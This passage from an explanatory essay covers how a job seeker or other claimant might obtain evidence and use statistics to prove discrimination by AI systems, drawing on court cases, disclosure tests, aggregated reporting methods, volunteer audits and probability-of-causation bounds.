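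Discovery has been much slower. In February 2024 the magistrate judge, Sunil Harjani, limited the first phase mainly to finding out which tools State Farm used. According to the docket in Clearinghouse's online case history, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the plaintiffs did not know whether any such tools existed, and State Farm "did not seem entirely sure".

The first phase produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that there were nearly two dozen tools. But when the plaintiffs asked how claims moved between the tools, or whether some could detect bias, State Farm's lawyers objected that the questions went beyond the first phase. On 14 January 2025 a new magistrate judge, Jeffrey Gilbert, mostly refused to order more disclosure, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025).

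State Farm then asked the court to decide, on this limited record, whether the case could proceed as a class action. It argued that employees had handled every claim individually, so a racial gap would not show that the software was responsible. In June 2025 the court rejected that request and ordered the second phase. The plaintiffs now want each tool's inputs and outputs for each claim, plus each claimant's race and waiting time. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, and no court had decided whether the tools disadvantaged Black customers.

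State Farm's argument could be right. If staff ignored the tools' warnings, the tools did not cause the delays. Only records of individual claims can show whether staff ignored them, so the argument is a reason to disclose those records. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery largely to whether its software had replaced doctors' decisions about the named patients. A magistrate judge refused in the *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court, 2025).

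Ana's platform will probably say that recruiters choose whom to contact. She should ask for the list each recruiter saw and the names each one selected. If she never appeared on the lists, recruiters did not reject her, but the platform's argument is much stronger if she appeared and they passed over her.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some material confidential. A rival could copy a ranking method, and candidates who knew the exact weights could write profiles to exploit them. Judges can reduce these risks with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. For the most sensitive documents, a judge can allow access only to outside lawyers and experts, so Ana might never see some of the evidence that helps her win.

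A company can set conditions so strict that access is useless. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's developer offered to let the defence read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, and take only handwritten notes. The offer also imposed automatic liability of $1 million and required $3 million of insurance. The court found that these terms would prevent a meaningful review.

Claimants and companies also dispute whether a claimant's lawyers can share the documents they receive. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled on this in August 2026 in *Foor v. State Farm*, a case about a damaged roof that did not involve AI. Santiago (2026), in *Alabama court lets lawyers share State Farm's confidential claims materials*, reports that policyholders' lawyers may reuse the material in related cases, within limits. The US Chamber of Commerce and another business group had objected that the lower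 court's protective order gave lawyers "unfettered, nationwide use" of State Farm's secrets, according to Rabb (2026), in *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits*. The Alabama Supreme Court tightened the order, and anyone who receives the material must obey it. Sharing could save a later claimant from fighting for the same documents, but the ruling binds only Alabama's courts.

Privacy is a stronger objection when the evidence includes strangers' conversations. In December 2025, the court in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. Removing names reduces the intrusion, but people may still identify themselves in the text. In Ana's case, the other bookkeepers have a similar interest in keeping their memories private. The platform could process their records on its own servers and give her expert only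 the results.

A company's claim that retrieving records would cost too much needs checking, because the company controls how its data is stored. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. When some of them sued, the agency proposed to retrieve records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the page. Opposing lawyers said that one database query could export everything. The judge wanted to hear from technical staff before deciding what was possible, but would not let the agency measure the cost by the most laborious method.

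Courts sometimes accept the objection. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors asked for the raw data from which Meta had selected examples to refine its Llama models. The judge refused, partly because a Meta technical paper had described that data as "massive" compared with what the company used.

A company may also say someone else has the records. In *Mobley*, Workday said applicants' records belonged to its customers, and the customers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday. Ana should therefore send matching requests to the platform and the developer at the same time. Getting records from the developer may be harder if it is not a defendant. In *Huskey*, the court paused subpoenas to seven outside companies while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order, and granted that request nine months later.

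### A test for deciding what to disclose

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test that judges could use within the existing rules.

First, the judge compares what each side has under the seven headings. The test ends if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company has. The second condition prevents pointless requests, but it causes a problem with adaptive systems. If the platform has deleted both the March model and the log, even it may be unable to establish what happened. The test could then end in the platform's favour, and Ana would have to rely on the penalties for destroying evidence.

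Second, the judge identifies the minimum access that would reproduce what the claimant alleges. In a hiring case, this might mean the ability to run the system, the employer's instructions to it, and an anonymised sample of applications. Other requests pass if they offer at least as much benefit for each unit of risk:

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \geq \frac{\text{benefit of minimum access}}{\text{risk of minimum access}}$$

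Risk is the harm that disclosure could do to the company, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to create equivalent access herself. This definition of benefit can give odd results.

Suppose Ana would have to spend $200,000 to imitate a supervised test of the March system. The test carries a 1% risk of a leak that would cost the company $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000, so the ratio of her cost to the company's expected loss is 20. Recreating the model's weights would cost $50 million, and giving her a copy carries a 5% risk of a $40 million loss, an expected loss of $2 million. That ratio is 25, so the request for the weights passes even though Ana doesn't need them.

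Cen and colleagues expect a request for the model's weights to fail in a hiring case because the weights would add too little evidence to justify the extra risk. That result is sensible, but it requires judges to measure the benefit of access by how much it would help answer the disputed question, not by what the weights would cost to recreate.

Third, the company can offer a substitute, such as a secure testing environment or a review by a neutral expert. The substitute must let the claimant prove the same thing, and its ratio of benefit to risk must be no worse than that of the evidence it replaces. A company that cares most about secrecy could even accept an adverse inference, which means the judge or jury may assume the undisclosed evidence would have hurt the company's case.

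This step depends on the researchers' claim that one kind of access can often replace another. By running a model and reading its logs, a claimant can answer many questions that might otherwise lead them to demand the weights. Good documentation and enough computing power can also make up for limited access to the model. A substitute fails if it leaves out the disputed fact. For example, a test of the July version can't show how the March version treated the claimant if the two versions behave differently.

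A substitute can also leave the claimant dependent on the company. OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data only on machines it provided. The newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching before their programs and results disappeared from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but the newspapers could not rely on it without the folder structure and file names. They blamed OpenAI's engineers for the loss, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines.

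### What Ana should ask for

Ana's main question is whether the arthritis note cost her places on shortlists in March. To answer it, she needs:

- the logs of searches for bookkeepers near her home from February to April, showing her rank and what the model received about her;
- the dates and contents of any changes to the model, memory system or instructions during those months;
- a supervised test of the March version on five of those searches, with the arthritis note, with a harmless note and with neither.

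She should ask for the logs first. If they show that neither the note nor the conversation behind it reached the model, the test is unnecessary. If they show that either did, the test can begin. It would take 2,400 runs, with 160 for each version of each search. At an assumed ten cents each, the runs would cost $240, although staff time would cost much more.

The platform could keep the model and the other candidates' profiles on its own servers. Ana's expert would write the test, watch it run and receive a record of whether she made each shortlist. The expert should also be able to check that the platform is running the March version and should keep a copy of the results elsewhere. Ana does not need the source code, the weights or the training data.

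For her disparate impact claim about age, she could request a monthly table of how many bookkeepers the system considered and how many it recommended, by age or graduation year. She could calculate selection ratios from the table, which needs no names. But the platform may not have the figures. In a case against CoreLogic, which screened tenants for landlords, the company had recorded race only for applicants who matched a criminal record, so nobody could compare rates across all applicants.

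If the two sides cannot agree on a test, the judge can appoint a neutral expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, though judges rarely do. Using a neutral expert would save the platform from having to show its system to an expert working for its opponent, and the judge from having to choose between two paid witnesses. But a neutral expert's mistake could decide the case, so Ana's own expert should still see the method and the raw results.

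### What it costs one person

The company usually pays to produce its own documents, but Ana must pay to have someone analyse them. At an assumed $400 an hour, the 150 hours that the newspapers spent on their search would cost $60,000. If Ana lost $50,000 in earnings, her expert alone would cost more than she lost. The platform could also argue that her modest loss justifies limiting discovery, since proportionality depends partly on the money at stake. She can answer that, under the same rule, it also depends on the importance of the issues and who has the information.

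Judges can reduce the cost by ordering a sample of the evidence first. Laura Zubulake, who sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination, wanted emails stored on backup tapes. The judge had UBS restore a few tapes to see whether they contained anything useful, and then ordered it to restore the rest. Zubulake had to pay a quarter of the restoration cost. Cen and colleagues offer her case as a model because the judge turned existing principles into a test that other courts could reuse.

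If Ana wins, the company generally has to pay her lawyer's reasonable fees under the discrimination laws. A lawyer may therefore take her case without advance payment, but only if the case looks strong enough before discovery. Four people who sued the contractors behind MiDAS settled for $180,000 in total.

Inexperience with expert evidence can also harm a claimant's case. In the MiDAS case, the plaintiffs chose Christian Sandvig, whose work on sock-puppet audits appears above, as an expert. The judge barred his testimony because the plaintiffs' lawyers had named him only to rebut the other side's experts and had not filed the full report that his evidence required.

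### When Ana cannot go to court

Ana may have accepted an arbitration clause when she joined the platform, which would send her dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. The Supreme Court held in *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991) that such clauses can cover age discrimination claims, even though arbitration usually offers less discovery. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), it held that employers can use arbitration clauses to make workers bring claims individually.

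An arbitrator can order the platform to produce the same logs and allow the same supervised test. Getting evidence from the developer is harder if it is not part of the arbitration, because several federal appeals courts have held that arbitrators cannot make outsiders hand over documents before a hearing. Ana might have to call the developer's staff to a hearing and ask them to bring the documents, which would leave her expert little time to study them.

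She should check whether the terms let her opt out of arbitration and by what date, since some companies allow about 30 days. She can also argue that the sign-up page never made the arbitration clause clear. The clause does not stop her from filing a charge with the EEOC, and under *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) the agency can still sue the company in court. The agency could then use discovery, but it sues in very few cases.

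## Can other people's experiences prove one person's case?

If Ana stops hearing from employers in March, she may just be unlucky, but luck is a poor explanation if hundreds of other bookkeepers over 50 stop hearing from them in the same month. Each person's evidence is only a few saved chats and a lack of replies, but by combining it they may be able to show a disparity before anyone sues.

Scattered complaints sometimes lead a company to change an AI system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault seemed to affect everyone and made entertaining posts. A fault that makes older bookkeepers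 miss out on a few interviews would not affect everyone or make entertaining posts. The researchers know of no public system in mainstream use that collects people's reports about a particular AI system and looks for patterns in them.

Other fields have such systems. American health officials run VAERS, a database of reported side effects from vaccines, and check whether any side effect appears unusually often. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must answer the customer, but nobody has to find out whether the bank treats a whole group badly.

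### Turning reports into a test

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect such patterns. People who believe a system harmed them file a report and give details such as their age and sex. For each group $G$, the organisation that collects the reports compares the group's share of reports, $\mu_G$, with its share of users, $\mu_G^0$. If people over 50 are 20% of the job seekers on Ana's platform and file 35% of the reports, their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of users.

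The organisation chooses a threshold $\beta$ and tests the hypothesis that

$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

With $\beta = 1.75$, it needs convincing evidence that people over 50 file more than 35% of reports in the long run, not just in the first few weeks.

Reports arrive one at a time, so Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking. One of them works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that more than 35% of reports will come from people over 50. With a bet of a certain size, each report from an older user multiplies the money by 1.325, and each report from a younger user multiplies it by 0.825. If exactly 35% come from older users, the bets are fair:

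$$0.35 \times 1.325 + 0.65 \times 0.825 = 1$$

If someone starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting lasts. The tester can therefore check the money after every report and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If half the reports come from older users, reaching $20 takes about 67 reports. Testing ten groups at once raises the target to $200, which takes about 120 reports.

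### From reports to risk

A group may file more reports because the system harms it more or because its members complain more readily. The ratio of the two shares combines both:

$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = \text{relative risk} \times \text{relative reporting}$$

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, again divided by the average. In the example that Dai and colleagues give, no group over-reports by more than 25%, so relative reporting is at most 1.25. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, its relative risk is at least

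$$\frac{1.75}{1.25} = 1.4$$

Suppose Ana's platform has 10,000 job seekers, 2,000 of them over 50. It harms 1,000 users, who file 200 reports, or one for every five people harmed. Older users file 70 of the reports. If they report 25% more readily than average, they file one for every four people harmed, so their 70 reports represent 280 people. That is 14% of older users, compared with 10% of all users. A court would compare older users with younger ones, whose rate is 9%, so the older users' risk is about 1.6 times as high.

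The conclusion depends on the 25% limit. If people over 50 report 75% more readily than average, the organisation would expect the same 70 reports from a platform that treats all ages alike.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied the method to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups by age and sex, with a threshold of 2. When they processed the reports in their original order, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, while someone running the test in early 2021 would first have needed a warning from doctors.

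For mortgages they had to simulate the reports. They used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants at three large American lenders, and divided people into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted it as harm when a lender refused someone with a healthy ratio of debt to income. The table gives the betting test's average results for three patterns of reporting:

| Who is most likely to report | Highest relative reporting of any group | Reports before the first alarm (threshold 1.2) | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first alarm (threshold 1.8) | True relative risk of the flagged group |
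|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

At least one group broke the 25% limit in every row, although about 95% of groups in the first row stayed within it. The betting test still found groups that lenders refused unusually often. A faster test was less reliable. When its threshold was 1.6 and reports came mainly from people with poor finances, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

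A high relative risk doesn't prove discrimination. For example, a lender may refuse someone with little debt because they missed payments in the past. A strict threshold can also require thousands of reports, and few job platforms would attract that many.

### Who reports, and about which system?

Reports about Ana's platform could understate or overstate the problem. Most people the assistant leaves off a shortlist never find out, so they can't report it. If a charity for older workers advertises the reporting form, its members will report more readily than other users. People could also file false reports to damage the platform. The organisation could check a random sample of reports against users' exported data. It could also check who complains about something unrelated to age, such as the app crashing. If people over 50 file 35% of those complaints too, they probably just complain more.

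The organisation also needs to know each group's share of users, which the platform may refuse to disclose or may never have calculated.

Updates cause a different problem because the basic test treats all reports as evidence about one stable system. Suppose people over 50 are 20% of users, and they file 60 of the 300 reports about experiences before the March update and 40 of the 100 about experiences after it. Their share of reports equals their share of users before the update and is twice as large afterwards, but combining all the reports gives 25%, only 1.25 times their share of users. The organisation should therefore record when each experience happened and start a new count after each known update. Each new count is another test that could raise a false alarm, and if a platform changes every week, there will be few reports about any one version.

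Personalization means that even people who use the same version may get different treatment. Pooling their experiences partly helps, because accidental differences between users' histories tend to cancel out across thousands of people, but systematic differences do not. If older users more often ask for short commutes, for example, the platform can offer that as the explanation for their different results. Pooling can also hide harm if the assistant penalises older bookkeepers but favours older managers.

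### When volunteers check prices together

A volunteer audit can avoid the problem of updates by having everyone check at the same time. In September 2025 three American organisations did this with the grocery delivery company Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at Target and Safeway stores. Volunteers, most of them on video calls, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 people who submitted data, 193 had complete and correct files.

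About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and as much as 23% above it. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

Unlike Ana, a volunteer who saw $123.93 could prove worse treatment by pointing to a real person who got a lower price. But the researchers found no significant link between prices and shoppers' age, race, sex or income. Instacart said it assigned customers to price groups at random, without using personal data. The results fit that explanation, although a sample of 193 people across five stores could be too small to show a slight difference between demographic groups.

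The researchers estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. This estimate assumes the family always gets the high prices, which is unlikely if the assignment is random and changes over time. Instacart announced in December that it was ending the tests (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). The volunteers had changed the company's behaviour, although they had not proved discrimination against anyone.

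### When drivers pool their pay records

Companies' own records can show what happened last year, which screenshots cannot. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the pay of 258 Uber drivers in Britain. The drivers had used their data protection rights to get their records, with help from Worker Info Exchange, which supports gig workers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

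In 2023 Uber replaced its fixed 25% commission with dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The researchers had complete records for 114 drivers for a year before and after the change. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average pay, counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour.

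Uber's median share of fares rose to 29%, although the mean stayed at 25% and Uber had said its share remained stable. On some trips, it took more than half. It also took a larger share of expensive trips, so its revenue after paying drivers rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. No driver could have discovered this pattern from one account.

The drivers volunteered, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to. The researchers could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as more drivers competing for work. They also had no usable figures on Uber's share for the year before the change, because a field in Uber's data had stopped showing the passenger's fare. Anyone who pools exports should check that each field keeps the same meaning after an update.

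European users of Ana's platform could make the same kind of request for their search rankings and compare the results by age, but they would depend on the platform to answer. *FairFare* (2025), which describes a tool for pooling American drivers' data, reports that companies hampered Worker Info Exchange's earlier efforts by failing to comply.

### Which rejections did discrimination cause?

Suppose pooled records show that a hiring system rejects 65% of women and 50% of equally qualified men, the same rates as in the earlier example of a screening tool. Of every 100 women, it rejects 15 more than it would at the men's rate, and these excess rejections make up about 23% of the women's rejections:

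$$\frac{65-50}{65} \approx 0.23$$

As before, the figures do not show which women would have advanced. It is also wrong to tell each rejected woman that there is a 23% chance that her sex was the cause, because the true chance could be much higher. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give limits for this chance. With $r_w$ as the women's rejection rate and $r_m$ as the men's, the limits are

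$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{r_m}{r_w}\right) \;\le\; \text{chance that sex was the cause} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-r_m}{r_w}\right)$$

Here they are 23% and 77%. Two very different systems could produce the same rejection rates:

| Of 100 women | Being a woman never helps | Being a woman helps some and hurts others |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, but would have advanced as men | 15 | 50 |
| Rejected either way | 50 | 15 |
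| Advanced either way | 35 | 0 |
| Advanced, but would have been rejected as men | 0 | 35 |
| Share of rejections caused by sex | 15 of 65 (23%) | 50 of 65 (77%) |

The system in the last column might favour women for office jobs and men for management. More data on overall rejection rates would not show which column describes the real system. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the same point about the best possible group data.

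In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her explanation is more likely than not. A range from 23% to 77% neither proves nor disproves that her sex caused her rejection. The lower limit passes 50% only if the system rejects women at more than twice the rate of men. That can be impossible in a competitive market. If a system rejects 98% of women and 96% of men, it selects men at twice the rate of women, but the chance that sex caused any particular woman's rejection is between 2% and 4%.

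Better information about the claimant can narrow the range. If the system rejects 90% of women with her qualifications and 30% of men with the same qualifications, the lower limit for her is 67%. General information about how the system works may help less. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, studied cases where researchers know an intermediate step for the group but not for the claimant. Such a step might be whether the system inferred a career break. This knowledge sometimes reduced the upper limit but never raised the lower one, which is the limit a claimant needs to raise.

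### Is it fair to decide a case on statistics alone?

Philosophers often discuss this question through a hypothetical case. A bus injures a woman on a dark road, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that one company owns 80% of the town's buses. Many people think a court should not make that company pay, although they might accept the testimony of a witness who was right 80% of the time. One explanation is that a witness's statement normally depends on which bus was there, whereas the company would own 80% of the buses whichever one had hit her. A rule that relied on market share would also make the largest company pay for every accident in which the bus was unidentified, while smaller companies would pay for none.

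The philosopher Lewis Ross argues that courts should sometimes rely on statistics alone, because refusing can seriously wrong the person who was harmed. American courts faced this problem with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made it, and decades later most daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

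The law is inconsistent here. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts reject bare statistics in many kinds of case but accept them in lawsuits over harmful substances. *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions* argues that rejecting statistical evidence becomes harder to defend as different kinds of it accumulate. Ana might combine pooled reports, an audit using invented user accounts, and a sudden drop in recommendations after the update. Together, the three are stronger than any one alone only if they do not share the same weakness.

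Selection rates are better evidence than the number of buses because they result from what the defendant did. A company that rejects equally qualified women more often has treated women as a group worse, even if nobody can identify which women lost jobs as a result. A rejected woman still doesn't know whether her sex made the difference, whereas the *Sindell* plaintiffs knew that the drug had harmed them but not which company was responsible.

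### How courts get from the group to the individual

American courts can avoid the problem by first deciding whether the company discriminated against the group. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government sued a trucking company that had eight Black drivers among its 1,828 long-distance drivers. It also presented more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that once the government proves discrimination was the company's regular practice, the court presumes that each rejected member of the group was a victim. The company must then prove that it had a lawful reason for rejecting that person.

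The burden of proof matters a great deal when group figures leave a range from 23% to 77%. If neither side has other evidence, the side that must prove whether the woman's sex was the cause loses. The Court also allowed relief for people who had never applied, if they could show that they would have done so without the discrimination. Ana could argue that she is in a similar position, because the platform never told her about the vacancies.

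She could not use this method in a lawsuit of her own. Several federal appeals courts limit it to government lawsuits and class actions, although an individual can still offer group statistics as part of her evidence. The members of a class must also have something in common. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women because local managers decided pay and promotions without a common policy. It also refused to let a court examine a sample of the women and apply the average result to everyone.

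The women who sued Wal-Mart could not point to a common policy. A hiring system used on everybody could be one, as Mobley argues in the collective action against Workday. The platform would reply that personalization gives each user a different system. Ana's lawyers would then need to identify something shared, such as one model or one hidden instruction that affected everyone in the class.

The Supreme Court was more willing to accept averages in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant wanted pay for time spent putting on protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. An expert estimated the average time from 744 video observations, and the Court allowed the workers to rely on that estimate. The ruling offers some help to people whose employer failed to keep records. But every worker had put on gear and the only question was how long it took, whereas many rejected applicants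 may have lost nothing.

If individual hearings cannot identify the victims, a court can divide the group's loss among its members. A federal appeals court favoured this approach in *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), where eight firefighters had competed for two promotions. In the example of 65 rejected women, suppose each of the 15 lost places was worth $20,000. Dividing the $300,000 equally would give each woman about $4,600. The company would pay for the harm it did. But if being a woman never helped an applicant, 50 of the women would receive money for jobs they would not have got anyway, and the other 15 would receive less than a quarter of what they lost.

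A court can also order a company to change its system without deciding what each person lost. Settlements often combine such a change with payments. In 2024 the tenant-screening company SafeRent settled a class action brought by renters with housing vouchers, who said its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with vouchers.

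If the company has kept the system and its logs, an expert can run a substitution test on each woman's application to see how the software would have treated her if she had been recorded as a man, which is impossible with a human recruiter. The court could then divide the money according to how much being recorded as a woman lowered each applicant's chances.
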